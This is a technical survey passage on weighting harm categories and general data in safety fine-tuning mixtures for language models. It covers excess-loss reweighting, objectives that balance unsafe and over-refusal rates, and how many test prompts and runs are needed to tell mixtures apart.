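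A safety fine-tuning run may be too short for this method. Chen and colleagues used 40,000 training steps for seven domains, whereas the invented dataset takes 625 steps at a batch size of 64. If the developer divided those steps into five rounds and gave each category two intervals of two steps per round, the intervals would together use about a quarter of the training. The loss might also change too little in two steps to measure the difference between categories. Longer intervals and a single round of estimation would be more realistic.

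### AutoMixAlign and preference data

*AutoMixAlign* (Corrado, Katz-Samuels and colleagues, 2025) applies excess loss to post-training. It is the closest transfer of online reweighting to safety data, but its tasks are broad goals such as helpfulness, coding and harmlessness. All the safety data forms one task, so the experiments don't test weights for separate harm categories.

The method uses direct preference optimization. For a prompt x with a better response $y_+$ and a worse one $y_-$, the loss is

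$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_+\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_-\mid x)}\right)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ gives the trained model's probabilities, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives those of the starting model, σ is the logistic function and β sets the scale. Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. It falls as the model comes to favour the better response more strongly than it did at the start.

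Corrado and colleagues first train a specialist model on each task's data alone and record its loss on every one of those examples. They then train a generalist model on all tasks, aiming for

$$\min_\theta\; \max_i\; \frac{1}{|D_i|}\sum_{z\in D_i}\max\{L(\theta,z)-L(\theta_i,z),\,0\}$$

where $D_i$ is the data for task i and $\theta_i$ is its specialist. The maximum over i selects the task on which the generalist is furthest behind. The maximum inside the sum clips the excess loss at zero, so an example stops contributing once the generalist matches the specialist on it. DoReMi also clips the excess loss when it updates the weights, but it trains the proxy on the ordinary loss. AutoMixAlign trains the generalist on the clipped loss as well.

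Two algorithms solve this problem. The reweighting version draws equally from all tasks and multiplies their losses by the weights. The resampling version uses the weights to set how often it draws from each task, which avoids using computation on examples with low weights. Either version takes about twice the computation of an ordinary preference run, because the specialists together need as many updates as the generalist.

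The difference between the two versions matters when tasks vary greatly in size. Corrado and colleagues combined 10,000 safety examples with ten copies of the same 250 coding examples, treating each copy as a separate task. In one epoch, the reweighting version trained on only about 1,136 safety examples, and its rate of non-toxic responses never exceeded 90%. The resampling version shifted towards the safety data, and its rate quickly reached almost 100%. A developer who splits a taxonomy finely could have the same problem with the reweighting version.

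The experiment on helpfulness and harmlessness used a 7-billion-parameter model. IFEval measures how often a model follows instructions exactly, AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers its answers to another model's, and ToxiGen measures the share of responses that are not toxic.

| Method | IFEval | AlpacaEval | ToxiGen | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Starting model | 35.30 | 8.64 | 51.60 | 31.85 |
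| Proportional sampling | 41.22 | 6.90 | 99.99 | 49.37 |
| Uniform sampling | 44.18 | 15.51 | 99.93 | 53.21 |
| AutoMixAlign, reweighting | 44.55 | 16.21 | 99.74 | 53.50 |
| AutoMixAlign, resampling | 44.55 | 16.88 | 99.99 | 53.81 |

Reweighting scored 0.29 points higher than uniform sampling and resampling scored 0.60 higher, but neither gain came from safety. ToxiGen scores were close to 100% for every mixture, so they could not have shown an improvement. On IFEval, which has 541 prompts, the gain is two more prompts answered correctly. Corrado and colleagues evaluated one trained model per method, and a second run might have reversed differences this small.

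AutoMixAlign's largest gain over uniform sampling, 9.42 points, comes from an experiment with helpfulness, coding and harmlessness. The uniformly sampled model did badly there, scoring well below the starting model on both coding tests. The same AutoMixAlign model was only 3.43 points ahead of proportional sampling. It also gave toxic responses to about 4.1% of the ToxiGen prompts, compared with 0.01% under uniform sampling. The model with the best average was therefore somewhat less safe than the uniformly sampled one, even though the method aims to improve the worst task.

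Adaptive weights account for only 1.77 of the 9.42 points. When Corrado and colleagues kept the weights equal but trained on the clipped excess loss, the average rose from 44.96 to 52.61. Letting the weights change as well raised it to 54.38. Most of the gain came from no longer training on examples the model had already learned, which a developer can do without adjusting any weights.

The same ablations give a rough idea of how much scores vary by chance. When the weights are fixed and equal, reweighting and resampling should be almost the same procedure, yet they scored 52.61 and 52.05. This 0.56 difference is nearly as large as the best gain over uniform sampling in the helpfulness and harmlessness experiment.

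### Adaptive mixtures in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a method can set weights using the rewards for a model's own responses, without reference answers or specialists. *DataFlex-RL* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested three such methods on maths, logic and science, with no safety data. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model generated five responses to each prompt, and an automatic checker scored them.

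One method gave more prompts to domains with low recent rewards. Another favoured domains where rewards for the same prompt differed most, with a bonus for rarely sampled domains. The last favoured domains whose rewards were changing fastest, in either direction. Liang and colleagues ran each method with 12 random seeds and matched these runs to 12 runs with a fixed, equal mixture.

| Mixture | Average score | Difference from fixed mixture | 95% confidence interval |
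|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fixed, equal shares | 49.00 | | |
| Low recent rewards | 49.46 | +0.45 | −0.09 to 1.00 |
| Varied rewards | 49.61 | +0.61 | −0.02 to 1.25 |
| Fast-changing rewards | 49.16 | +0.16 | −0.61 to 0.93 |

All three averages are slightly higher than the fixed mixture's, but every interval includes zero. Reinforcement learning itself raised the score by an average of 7.76 points over the untrained model in 12 runs with prompts drawn equally from the three domains. Those runs averaged 49.77, higher than any of the adaptive mixtures. On a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, all three adaptive mixtures averaged lower than the fixed one.

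Liang and colleagues point out that these results don't prove the methods are equivalent, and that longer training or different settings might show a benefit. Their settings seem to permit only mild changes. With rewards between 0 and 1, the method based on low rewards multiplies a domain's share by at most e, about 2.7, relative to the best domain. If it ran on eight equally weighted harm categories and the model responded safely to 60% of sabotage prompts and 90% of all others, sabotage's weight would rise from 12.5% to only 16.2%.

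The methods also guaranteed each domain at least 5% of the prompts. These minimums would add up to 40% of the budget for eight harm categories and 160% for the 32 labels in *AgentDoG*, so a developer using those labels would have to lower the minimum.

Testing only some domains can also change which method appears best. In a separate comparison, Liang and colleagues ranked nine ways to choose or weight data, with and without the logic tests, and the two rankings had a correlation of −0.33. A safety developer who leaves a few harm categories out of the tests could similarly choose the wrong mixture.

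### Eight harm categories in 625 steps

Excess loss might fail for rare categories, such as sabotage in the invented dataset. With batches of 64, one pass over the 40,000 examples takes 625 steps. Under proportional weights, fraud appears almost twice per step, while sabotage appears 80 times in the whole run, or about once every eight steps. Each new estimate of the sabotage loss therefore comes from a single example, which may be unusually easy or hard. Averaging the losses on the last 50 sabotage examples would reduce the noise, but those examples would span about 390 steps, and the model would have changed since the early losses were measured.

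The algorithm also needs a rule for categories that are missing from a batch. Suppose fraud and sabotage both have an excess loss of 0.2, and a missing category is given an excess loss of zero. Over eight steps, fraud gets about seven updates and sabotage one, so sabotage's weight falls by about 70% relative to fraud's, even though the model's excess loss is the same on both.

The resampling version of AutoMixAlign compensates by dividing each category's excess loss by its weight, but this gives single examples too much influence. If sabotage has a weight of 2% and the only sabotage example in a batch has an excess loss of 0.1, the exponent in the weight update is 0.1/0.02, or 5. The update then multiplies sabotage's weight by e^5, or about 148, before rescaling.

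Slower updates would largely prevent such jumps. Corrado and colleagues used a step size of 1 in their experiments, but their proof that the method converges assumes 1/(4k) for k tasks, which is 1/32 for eight. At that step size, the same example multiplies the weight by only 1.17. The proof doesn't guarantee convergence in a short run. It covers only convex problems, and fine-tuning a language model isn't one. For eight tasks, it also requires more than 5,300 steps to come within 0.1 of the best possible worst-case loss.

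Drawing equally from every domain, as DoReMi does, makes the estimates less noisy but repeats the rare examples. If the general data counted as a ninth domain, the run would go through the 80 sabotage examples about 56 times and cut the general data from 36,000 draws to 4,444. The developer should therefore fix the general share at 90% and adapt only the weights within the safety part. Each step would then draw an average of about 0.8 examples from each category, and the run would go through the sabotage examples 6.25 times.

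A specialist trained on 80 examples may also memorise them, and AutoMixAlign measures its loss on those same examples. Suppose the specialist's loss on them is 0.05, but no model could get below 0.60 on new sabotage examples. A generalist that has learned everything useful about sabotage would still have an excess loss of 0.55. Sabotage's weight would keep rising until the generalist had memorised the examples too, without becoming any safer on new requests.

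The length of the specialist's training could decide whether sabotage gets too much weight or too little. Corrado and colleagues trained their specialists for three passes with batches of 256. At those settings, a specialist with 80 examples would get only about three updates, and its loss would stay near the starting value of 0.69. The generalist would soon do better by learning from other categories, so sabotage's excess loss would drop to zero and its weight would fall. These are inferences, because the smallest tasks in the *AutoMixAlign* experiments had 250 examples.

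Smoothing limits the damage but does not remove the cause. Corrado and colleagues used c = 0.1, which would keep each of eight categories' weights between 1.25% and 91.25%. The lower limit prevents any category from disappearing, but at the upper limit the run would go through all 80 sabotage examples every 14 steps.

Held-out losses address memorisation more directly. The developer could set aside 16 examples per category, measure each specialist's loss on its own category's examples once, and measure the generalist's loss on all of them every 25 steps. This adds about 3,300 evaluations to the 40,000 training examples. Each evaluation takes about a third of the computation of a training example, so total computation rises by less than 3%. This method also updates every category's estimate at the same time, whichever examples the recent batches contained.

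A specialist that has memorised its training examples will do poorly on held-out ones, so memorisation will no longer raise sabotage's weight. But the weight may then fall too far, because if the specialist is worse than the generalist on new requests, the excess loss is zero even when more sabotage data would help. For very small categories, one reference model trained on all the safety data, as in DoReMi, would probably give a better target than a specialist.

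Grouping small categories also helps. Xie and colleagues warned that with very fine domains, methods like theirs can put all the weight on a few worst-case examples. Combining sabotage with dangerous biology and chemistry creates a group of 200 examples, which appears about once every three steps and provides more data for a specialist. But the developer can no longer weight the two harms separately and has to choose the split within the group by another rule.

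The developer can check for noise by running the search twice with different random seeds and comparing the average weights. This takes little compute, about 4.7 GPU-hours per run by the earlier estimate. If the average weight for sabotage is 5% in one run and 30% in the other, neither value is a good reason to depart from uniform weights.

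## From perplexity to safety in each category

Even with a perfectly stable estimate of excess loss, a safety developer can use loss in place of the unsafe and over-refusal rates only if the mixtures that lower loss also lower those rates.

### Loss on a reference refusal

Suppose a held-out example pairs a harmful request with one reference refusal. The model could refuse in many other words, and a judge would accept them all. Over the whole response, the loss therefore has two parts:

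$$-\log P(\text{reference}) = -\log P(\text{refusal}) - \log P(\text{reference}\mid\text{refusal})$$

The first part depends on how often the model refuses, and the second on how often its refusals use exactly the reference wording.

A model might refuse the request 90% of the time but use the reference wording in only 1% of its responses. Its loss is then 4.61, of which 0.11 comes from the probability of refusing. If fine-tuning raises the reference wording to 60% of responses and leaves the total refusal rate at 90%, the loss falls by 89%, to 0.51, but the model is no safer.

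Differences in style between reference responses could mislead any method that compares losses between harm categories. Reference responses on self-harm might offer sympathy and a helpline number, while those on fraud might be a single sentence. A model that handles both safely in its own words could have a higher loss on self-harm, and the method would then give self-harm more weight because of how its reference responses are written. Excess loss doesn't solve the problem, because a specialist trained on the self-harm examples will have learned their style, so subtracting its loss won't remove the part of the model's loss that comes from style.

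Refusal may also depend mainly on the first few tokens of a response, according to earlier research that Zhang and colleagues cite in *DataRx*. A model that begins to refuse usually continues, and the loss on later tokens only measures how well it predicts the rest of the reference refusal, given the opening words. Suppose the first token of a 100-token refusal decides the outcome. If its probability falls from 90% to 10%, the average loss rises by only 0.022. An improvement of 0.03 on each of the other 99 tokens more than cancels this, so the average loss falls while the model goes from usually refusing to usually complying. Measuring the loss on only the first few tokens would help with this problem, but not with the variety of wordings.

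A simpler reason loss can fail to predict test results is that the held-out text doesn't resemble the test. Li and colleagues used their fine-tuning law to reweight Orca, an instruction collection whose four domains are older datasets, none of them about safety. The table gives the average held-out perplexity and the safety score, which again combines ToxiGen and TruthfulQA.

| Weights | Llama-3.1-70B perplexity | Llama-3.1-70B safety score | Qwen2.5-32B perplexity | Qwen2.5-32B safety score |
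|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Learned | 1.643 | 44.3 | 1.649 | 54.6 |
| Equal examples | 1.644 | 41.9 | 1.649 | 59.9 |
| Equal tokens | 1.666 | 49.4 | 1.666 | 58.5 |
| Original | 1.668 | 51.1 | 1.666 | 55.9 |

For Llama, the two mixtures with the lowest perplexity had the lowest safety scores. For Qwen, two mixtures with the same perplexity differed by 5.3 points on safety. Li and colleagues conclude that the validation data should closely match the test. They recommend defining domains by task, which makes it easier to collect matching validation data.

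Using harm categories as the domains would follow that advice, but it may not be enough. The Tulu 3 collection had a safety domain with its own held-out data, and safety perplexity still matched the safety score only loosely. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the original weights gave both the lowest safety perplexity and the lowest safety score of the four mixtures. For Qwen, equal tokens gave the highest of both. Four mixtures per model are too few to estimate a correlation, and a test of refusal might have matched perplexity more closely.

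### When more safety data makes a model less safe

Pretraining laws often assume that more data from a domain improves performance on that domain. Zhang and colleagues tested a similar assumption for safety by fine-tuning three chat models on each of seven ordinary tasks, including maths, medical questions and translation. For every hundred task examples, they added one safety example from either BeaverTails or Aegis, two open safety datasets. The table gives the unsafe rate (called the attack success rate in the paper), averaged over the seven tasks and three sets of harmful prompts.

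| Safety data added | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 20.24% | 19.06% | 78.75% |
| BeaverTails, random | 59.23% | 50.08% | 88.31% |
| BeaverTails, equal per harm category | 27.89% | 22.65% | 71.72% |
| BeaverTails, chosen by DataRx | 13.70% | 12.29% | 62.43% |
| Aegis, random | 7.50% | 13.77% | 37.77% |
| Aegis, equal per harm category | 6.04% | 5.65% | 32.90% |
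| Aegis, chosen by DataRx | 4.31% | 4.64% | 29.96% |

Random examples from BeaverTails made all three models less safe than they were with no safety data. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to noise in the dataset. In one example, the response to a question about slipping an insect into someone's food starts to explain how to do it.

The rows for equal drawing come close to testing uniform weights over harm categories, but they don't isolate the effect of the weights because equal drawing and DataRx keep only refusals of harmful requests, whereas random drawing keeps everything. Even with this filtering, equal drawing from BeaverTails left Llama and Qwen slightly less safe than they were without safety data.

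DataRx selects examples by comparing each reference response with what the model would have said anyway. It first records the model's internal activations on 100 refusals and 100 harmful answers, and averages each group. The refusal score R of a response is its similarity to the first average minus its similarity to the second. An example's value is then

$$R(\text{reference response}) - R(\text{model's own response})$$

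On a question about defacing Mount Rushmore, the reference refusal scored 0.14 and the model's own answer scored −0.10, so the example's value was the difference, 0.24. The insect example had a value of −0.27 because the model already refused the request and the reference response would have taught it to comply.

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave every training example the same one-sentence refusal. Examples that the model had previously answered unsafely still improved safety more than those it had already refused. So an example's effect on safety depends on the model's current behaviour, which loss on the reference wording may not reflect. Choosing the examples with the longest responses, which supply the most tokens, worked badly, and with Aegis it raised Llama's unsafe rate to 53.74%.

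Zhang and colleagues also varied the share of safety data while fine-tuning on maths problems. With randomly drawn BeaverTails examples, safety got worse as the share rose. With Aegis, a small amount greatly reduced the unsafe rate, but adding more sometimes raised it again. They suggest that the model may have overfitted to the particular risks in the selected examples. Over-refusal generally rose as the unsafe rate fell.

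A larger safety set can also damage other abilities. *Equilibrate RLHF* (Tan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) mixed safety data with about 260,000 general examples for preference optimization. On 10,000 difficult prompts from a search app, Llama 3 8B gave safe responses 53.8% of the time before this training, 70.9% after training with 20,000 safety examples, and 77.6% with 60,000. Its average score on general benchmarks was 67.3% both before training and with 20,000 safety examples, but fell to 59.8% with 60,000. The additional 40,000 examples therefore improved safety less than the first 20,000 and reduced general performance far more. A Qwen model followed nearly the same pattern.

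Tan and colleagues found that the effect of adding safety data depended on the kind of harm. For prompts that showed malicious intent without naming anything dangerous, about 3,000 examples were enough, and more made little difference. For prompts whose danger could only be recognized with factual knowledge, safety kept rising with more data, but no training method they tried raised it above 90%. They attribute this limit to missing knowledge. For example, acetomorphine is another name for heroin and acetaminophen is a common painkiller, so a model that can't tell them apart will either answer a dangerous question or refuse a harmless one. Letting the model look up information and check its answers raised the safety score on such prompts from 72.9% to 90.1%.

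They then trained on 14,000 safety examples, 10,000 of them about dangerous facts. The Llama model responded safely to 90.2% of the difficult prompts and scored 67.9% on the general benchmarks. This is much better than the result with 60,000 examples, but they also used a new training method with the smaller set, one that concentrates on the most relevant parts of each response, so the balance of the data may explain only part of the improvement.

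### The best ratio for different models

The clearest failure comes from training on refusals alone. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna, 2026) tested five models on 10,823 harmless and 1,254 harmful Arabic prompts. After ten training steps with 32 refusals each, Llama and ALLaM, an Arabic model, refused at least 99.9% of the harmless prompts, and Fanar, another Arabic model, refused 96.0%. The two Qwen models took 30 steps to pass 80%. Loss on held-out refusals would probably have been low throughout training, so it would not have revealed that the models were refusing harmless prompts.

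Mixing in helpful responses prevented the collapse. Each cell in the table gives the over-refusal rate, followed by the share of harmful prompts the model refused.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | 20% refusals | 5% refusals |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ALLaM 7B | 19.4 / 86.2 | 25.8 / 94.7 | 17.7 / 92.4 |
| Fanar 9B | 28.8 / 74.7 | 13.3 / 86.8 | 8.6 / 79.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.6 / 79.6 | 34.9 / 96.2 | 26.1 / 93.5 |
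| Qwen2.5 3B | 9.5 / 71.1 | 32.4 / 95.8 | 22.6 / 92.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.3 / 69.9 | 27.8 / 95.8 | 18.8 / 92.0 |

Zbib and colleagues looked for the run with the least over-refusal that still refused at least 90% of harmful prompts. For four models, the fine-tuning data in that run contained 5% refusals. For Fanar it contained 20%, and the run averaged 89.95% over three seeds, which meets the target only when rounded. A developer who had used Qwen as a proxy for Fanar would have chosen too low a share of refusals.

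The refusal ratio only partly explains over-refusal. With 30% refusals, ALLaM's over-refusal rate was 39.9% after 50 steps and 19.5% after 200, a larger change than changing its ratio produced. Zbib and colleagues didn't equalize the amount of training between ratios, and they warn against reading the sweeps as causal. ALLaM's results at 20% refusals also vary between runs, with over-refusal as low as 12.2% in one.

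The refusal rate on harmful prompts is also an imperfect measure of safety, because some responses that aren't refusals are still safe. In a human audit of 44 responses to harmful prompts that were not effective refusals, 25 were harmful, nine mixed a refusal with some harmful content, six were confused or irrelevant, and four redirected the user safely. If one category produces more safe redirections than another, a search that counts only refusals as safe will give it more weight than it needs.

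### Three objectives

Once the developer measures behaviour directly, there are still several rates to combine into one objective. Let $u_i(w)$ be the unsafe rate in category i after training on mixture w, and $o(w)$ the over-refusal rate. The simplest objective is a weighted average:

$$\min_w \sum_i \gamma_i\, u_i(w)$$

where the severity weights $\gamma_i$ state how much a failure in each category counts, and sum to one. A second objective considers only the worst category, as AutoMixAlign does with excess loss:

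$$\min_w \max_i u_i(w)$$

A third minimizes the weighted average but rejects any mixture that exceeds a ceiling $c_i$ in some category or a ceiling $c_o$ on over-refusal:

$$\min_w \sum_i \gamma_i\, u_i(w)\quad\text{subject to}\quad u_i(w)\le c_i \text{ for every } i,\quad o(w)\le c_o$$

Suppose the developer in the invented example has tested three mixtures. The table shows four of the eight categories. The other four have low unsafe rates that are the same under all three mixtures.

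| Invented results | Mixture A | Mixture B | Mixture C |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sabotage share of the safety data | 2% | 20% | 8% |
| Unsafe rate, fraud | 2% | 8% | 6% |
| Unsafe rate, cyber-attack | 2% | 8% | 6% |
| Unsafe rate, self-harm | 4% | 8% | 6% |
| Unsafe rate, sabotage | 16% | 8% | 10% |
| Average of the four | 6% | 8% | 7% |
| Worst of the four | 16% | 8% | 10% |
| Over-refusal rate | 9% | 14% | 8% |

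With equal severity weights, the weighted average selects A, even though A complies with about one sabotage request in six. The worst-category objective selects B, which quadruples the unsafe rates for fraud and cyber-attack and has the most over-refusal. If every rate must be at most 10%, A fails on sabotage and B fails on over-refusal, so only C qualifies.

The first two objectives don't measure over-refusal. The developer could add the over-refusal rate to the average as another term, but would then have to decide how many needless refusals are as bad as one harmful answer.

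The worst-category objective has another weakness if Tan and colleagues are right about missing knowledge. When a category improves very slowly with more data, the search will keep increasing its share of the examples at the expense of the other categories. A ceiling limits how much the others can worsen, but there may be no mixture that satisfies every ceiling. When Zbib and colleagues raised their target from 90% to 95% refusal of harmful prompts, none of their Fanar runs met it. For the other four models, the lowest achievable over-refusal rate rose by between 7.8 and 23.4 percentage points. A developer whose runs all miss the target needs better examples or a different target.

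Severity weights can change the result as much as the choice of objective. If the other three categories share the remaining weight equally, A has the best weighted average when sabotage's weight is below about 36%, C when it is between 36% and 50%, and B when it is above 50%. No search can find the right weight, because training runs measure how often a model fails in each category, not how bad each failure is. Usage records can show how often people make each kind of request. If fraud requests are 100 times as common as sabotage requests, and the developer judges a sabotage failure to be 1,000 times as bad, then sabotage should count ten times as much as fraud. The factor of 1,000 is a policy judgement that the developer must be prepared to justify.

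Severity weights, which set how much each category counts in the objective, are also easy to confuse with mixture weights, which set its share of the training data. Li and colleagues ran a search in which only medical questions counted towards the objective. The best predicted mixture was 67.7% general data and 32.3% medical data, and it scored 76.8% on medical questions, against 76.4% for medical data alone. The difference is tiny, but it shows that a category can have all the weight in the objective without needing all the training data. Doubling the share of sabotage examples because sabotage is twice as serious would skip the search, which is supposed to determine that share.

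A developer can keep these decisions separate from training. The same 27 runs provide results for every category and for over-refusal, so the developer can fit a regression for each of the nine rates without extra runs. If the objective changes, only the final optimization has to be repeated. Zbib and colleagues recommend setting the target before choosing a configuration, which prevents the developer from picking ceilings to suit a favourite mixture.

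### What to fit

An unsafe rate must lie between 0 and 1, but a linear regression on the weights can easily predict −3%. A search would find that prediction very attractive. The usual remedy is to fit the logit, which is the logarithm of the odds:

$$\log\frac{u_i(w)}{1-u_i(w)} = a_i + \sum_j b_{ij}\, w_j$$

Here $a_i$ and $b_{ij}$ are fitted constants. Applying the inverse logit to the right-hand side always gives a rate between 0 and 1. A fall from 4% to 2% is also a larger change on the logit scale than one from 50% to 40%, which seems reasonable when the developer cares about rare failures.

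This formula can't represent a category that improves with some extra data and then gets worse, as sometimes happened with Aegis, because the predicted rate only rises or only falls between any two mixtures. Adding squares and products of the weights would allow a turning point but, as in *DomainPilot*, would take at least 36 runs for eight categories. Decision trees can also fit a turning point, but they need enough runs on both sides of it.

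The logit is hard to use when the unsafe rate is near zero. If none of the 50 responses in a category is unsafe, the measured logit is minus infinity. A common correction adds half a response to both the safe and unsafe counts. Going from no unsafe responses to one then raises the logit from −4.62 to −3.50, an increase of 1.12, while going from 25 to 26 raises it by only 0.08. In an ordinary regression on these logits, a single unsafe response in a category with almost none can therefore have a large influence on the estimated effect of the mixture.

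It is better to fit the counts directly. If $k_r$ of the 50 responses are unsafe in run r, and the formula predicts a rate $u_r$, the fit maximizes

$$\sum_r \big[k_r \log u_r + (50-k_r)\log(1-u_r)\big]$$

This is binomial regression, which accepts zeros without correction and accounts for how little information one response provides. But if a category has no unsafe responses in any run, the counts can't show which mixture is safer, even though the true rates may differ. The near-perfect ToxiGen scores in AutoMixAlign's helpfulness and harmlessness experiment had this problem.

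A graded judge score can preserve some of the lost information. On the 0 to 4 scale that Pham and colleagues used, a response's score can fall even if the response doesn't change from unsafe to safe. But the average score can also fall while the number of seriously harmful answers rises. For example, if 10 of 100 responses score 4 and the other 90 score 1, the average is 1.30. If 12 score 4 and 88 score 0 after a change of mixture, the average falls to 0.48. A developer could use the graded score to guide the search and still check the unsafe rate against each ceiling. For a category with no unsafe responses in any run, harder test prompts would probably be more useful than a finer scale.

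## Evaluation noise and the number of runs needed

An unsafe rate measured on 50 prompts is only an estimate. If the developer trained on the same mixture again and repeated the test, the result would probably change for three reasons. A different set of prompts might be easier or harder. The model might answer the same prompt differently, or the judge might score the answer differently. A new random seed, which sets details such as the order of the training examples, produces a slightly different model. A search can detect a difference between mixtures only if the difference is large compared with these errors or if the search averages over enough runs.

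### Fifty prompts per category

Suppose that a model's true unsafe rate for fraud is 10%, counted over all the requests that the test is supposed to represent. With n prompts, the standard error (the typical size of the error) is

$$\sqrt{\frac{u(1-u)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.1\times 0.9}{50}} = 0.042$$

or 4.2 percentage points. If the developer tests two such mixtures on 50 separate prompts each, the difference between them has a standard error √2 times as large, 6.0 points. The 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or about 12 points. One mixture could therefore score 14% and the other 4% by luck alone.

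The number of prompts needed to tell two unsafe rates apart is

$$n = (1.96+0.84)^2\;\frac{u_A(1-u_A)+u_B(1-u_B)}{(u_A-u_B)^2}$$

where 1.96 sets the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and 0.84 gives 80% power, meaning that the test detects a real difference four times out of five. For rates of 10% and 5%, this is 7.85 × 0.1375 / 0.0025, or about 430 prompts per category. Eight categories would need about 3,450 harmful prompts, while the developer in the invented example has 400.

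Ceilings on each category's unsafe rate are also unreliable with so few prompts. A mixture with a true unsafe rate of 5% in all eight categories would appear to exceed a 10% ceiling in at least one of them 27% of the time. A category with a true rate of 15% would appear to meet the same ceiling 22% of the time.

Public benchmarks also have few prompts per harm category. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) audited HELM Safety, a leaderboard that combines several safety tests. One of these tests, HarmBench, has about 400 prompts across seven harm categories, with between 22 and 100 in each. If a model gave no unsafe responses to the 22 prompts in the smallest category, the 95% Wilson interval (a confidence interval that works for small samples) for its rate of unsafe responses would still extend to 15%.

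The audit also found that three of the four refusal tests no longer separated the 81 models on the leaderboard. Average pass rates on these three were between 92% and 94%, compared with 67% on HarmBench. By the formula above, a test needs about 630 prompts to detect that a 7% failure rate has halved, but only about 100 to detect that a 33% rate has halved. A developer can therefore learn more from harder prompts than from a larger number of easy ones.

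### A scan with 16 safety prompts

*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) describes a mixture search that used very little test data. The researchers wanted to know how much general data to include with the safety examples when making a 1.72-billion-parameter Brazilian Portuguese model safer. They kept 1,539 refusals and 280 helpful responses fixed, varied the share of general data from 10% to 60%, and trained one model at each of six settings. They did not vary the shares of harm categories.

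| General data | Harmful prompts refused, of 16 | Harmless prompts refused, of 34 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 16 | 11 |
| 40% | 15 | 3 |
| 50% | 14 | 2 |
| 60% | 15 | 4 |

The fall in over-refusal from 11 prompts to two is probably real, since random variation in the choice of prompts would produce a gap this large only about 1% of the time. The safety results are much less informative. The six mixtures differ by at most two responses, and 14 refusals out of 16 gives a 95% interval of 64% to 97%. The rise in over-refusal at 60% is also two responses.

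Menezes and colleagues recommend 40% general data but treat the result as exploratory, because they had few prompts and only one training run per setting. They call for 150 to 300 prompts per category. They tested their finished model on 218 harmful and 184 harmless prompts, and the interval for its 97.2% refusal rate was much narrower, from 94.1% to 98.7%.

### Shared prompts and repeated responses

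Testing every mixture on the same prompts removes some of the noise, because an unusually hard set makes all of them look worse. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models on general benchmarks. When two models answered the same questions, the standard error of the difference between their scores was usually about the same as that of one model's score. In the fraud example, the same relationship would reduce the 95% margin from 12 points to about 8, and the developer would need about 215 prompts instead of 430 to tell 10% from 5%.

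Averaging several responses to each prompt helps further. Suppose that 40 of the 50 fraud prompts never get an unsafe response and the other ten do half the time. The measured difference between two equally safe mixtures would then have a standard error of 4.5 points with one response per prompt and 2.0 points with five. On HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems, Wang estimates that the smallest detectable difference between two typical models is 11 points with separate questions, 8 with shared questions, and between 2 and 4 with shared questions and averaging.

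Refusals vary enough between runs to affect evaluation results. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that at temperature 1, a common setting for random sampling, models refused with some random seeds and complied with others on 12% to 24% of prompts, depending on the model, when each prompt was run with five seeds. This happened on 5% to 12% of prompts even at temperature 0, where a model should always choose its most probable token. Sampling more responses to the same 50 prompts does not test how a model handles kinds of fraud that those prompts leave out, so a varied test set is still necessary.

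### Errors by the judge

A judge that makes mistakes changes the measured unsafe rate and also makes differences harder to detect. If it catches a share s of unsafe responses and wrongly flags a share f of safe ones, the measured rate is

$$u_{\text{measured}} = s\,u + f\,(1-u)$$

With s = 0.85 and f = 0.05, true rates of 10% and 5% become measured rates of 13% and 9%. Because the difference shrinks from five points to four and the measurements are noisier, the developer needs about 960 prompts per category instead of 430.

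False alarms matter most when a model is already quite safe. In the final test of the Portuguese model, an automatic check counted six of the 218 responses as failures to refuse. Menezes and colleagues read the six and found that four were refusals in unexpected wording and only one was a real safety failure, so the rate of harmful responses was 0.5% instead of 2.8%.

The wording of a judge's instructions can affect the measured rate of harmful responses more than the sample of prompts does. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) compares 12 versions of a judge's instructions, all with the same definition of harm. Claude Sonnet 4.6 applied each version to the same responses from six models. DeepSeek V3's harmful response rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, and some pairs of models changed places in the ranking. The table shows the shift for each HarmBench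 category beside the 95% margin of error that its number of prompts would give for a true rate of 10%.

| HarmBench category | Prompts | Margin from the choice of prompts (points) | Largest shift from judge wording (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Copyright | 100 | ±5.9 | 39.6 |
| Cybercrime | 67 | ±7.2 | 3.5 |
| Misinformation | 65 | ±7.3 | 5.4 |
| Illegal activities | 65 | ±7.4 or less | 3.1 |
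| Chemical and biological | 56 | ±7.9 | 4.3 |
| Harassment | 25 | ±11.8 | 0.0 |
| General harm | 22 | ±12.5 | 1.6 |

Most of the instability comes from copyright, where it is often debatable whether a paraphrase counts as harmful. The zero for harassment may only mean that the models gave no harmful responses on which the judge's verdicts could differ. Zhang did not compare the verdicts with human labels, so the experiment does not show which wording is most accurate.

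Using one judge with fixed instructions throughout the search removes this source of variation, but the judge may still be stricter in some categories than in others. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) compared automatic safety judges and found that each was more sensitive to certain kinds of harm. Two of the comparisons gave kappas of 0.47 and 0.48, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A search that minimizes the worst category's unsafe rate could therefore give more data to the category its judge treats most strictly.

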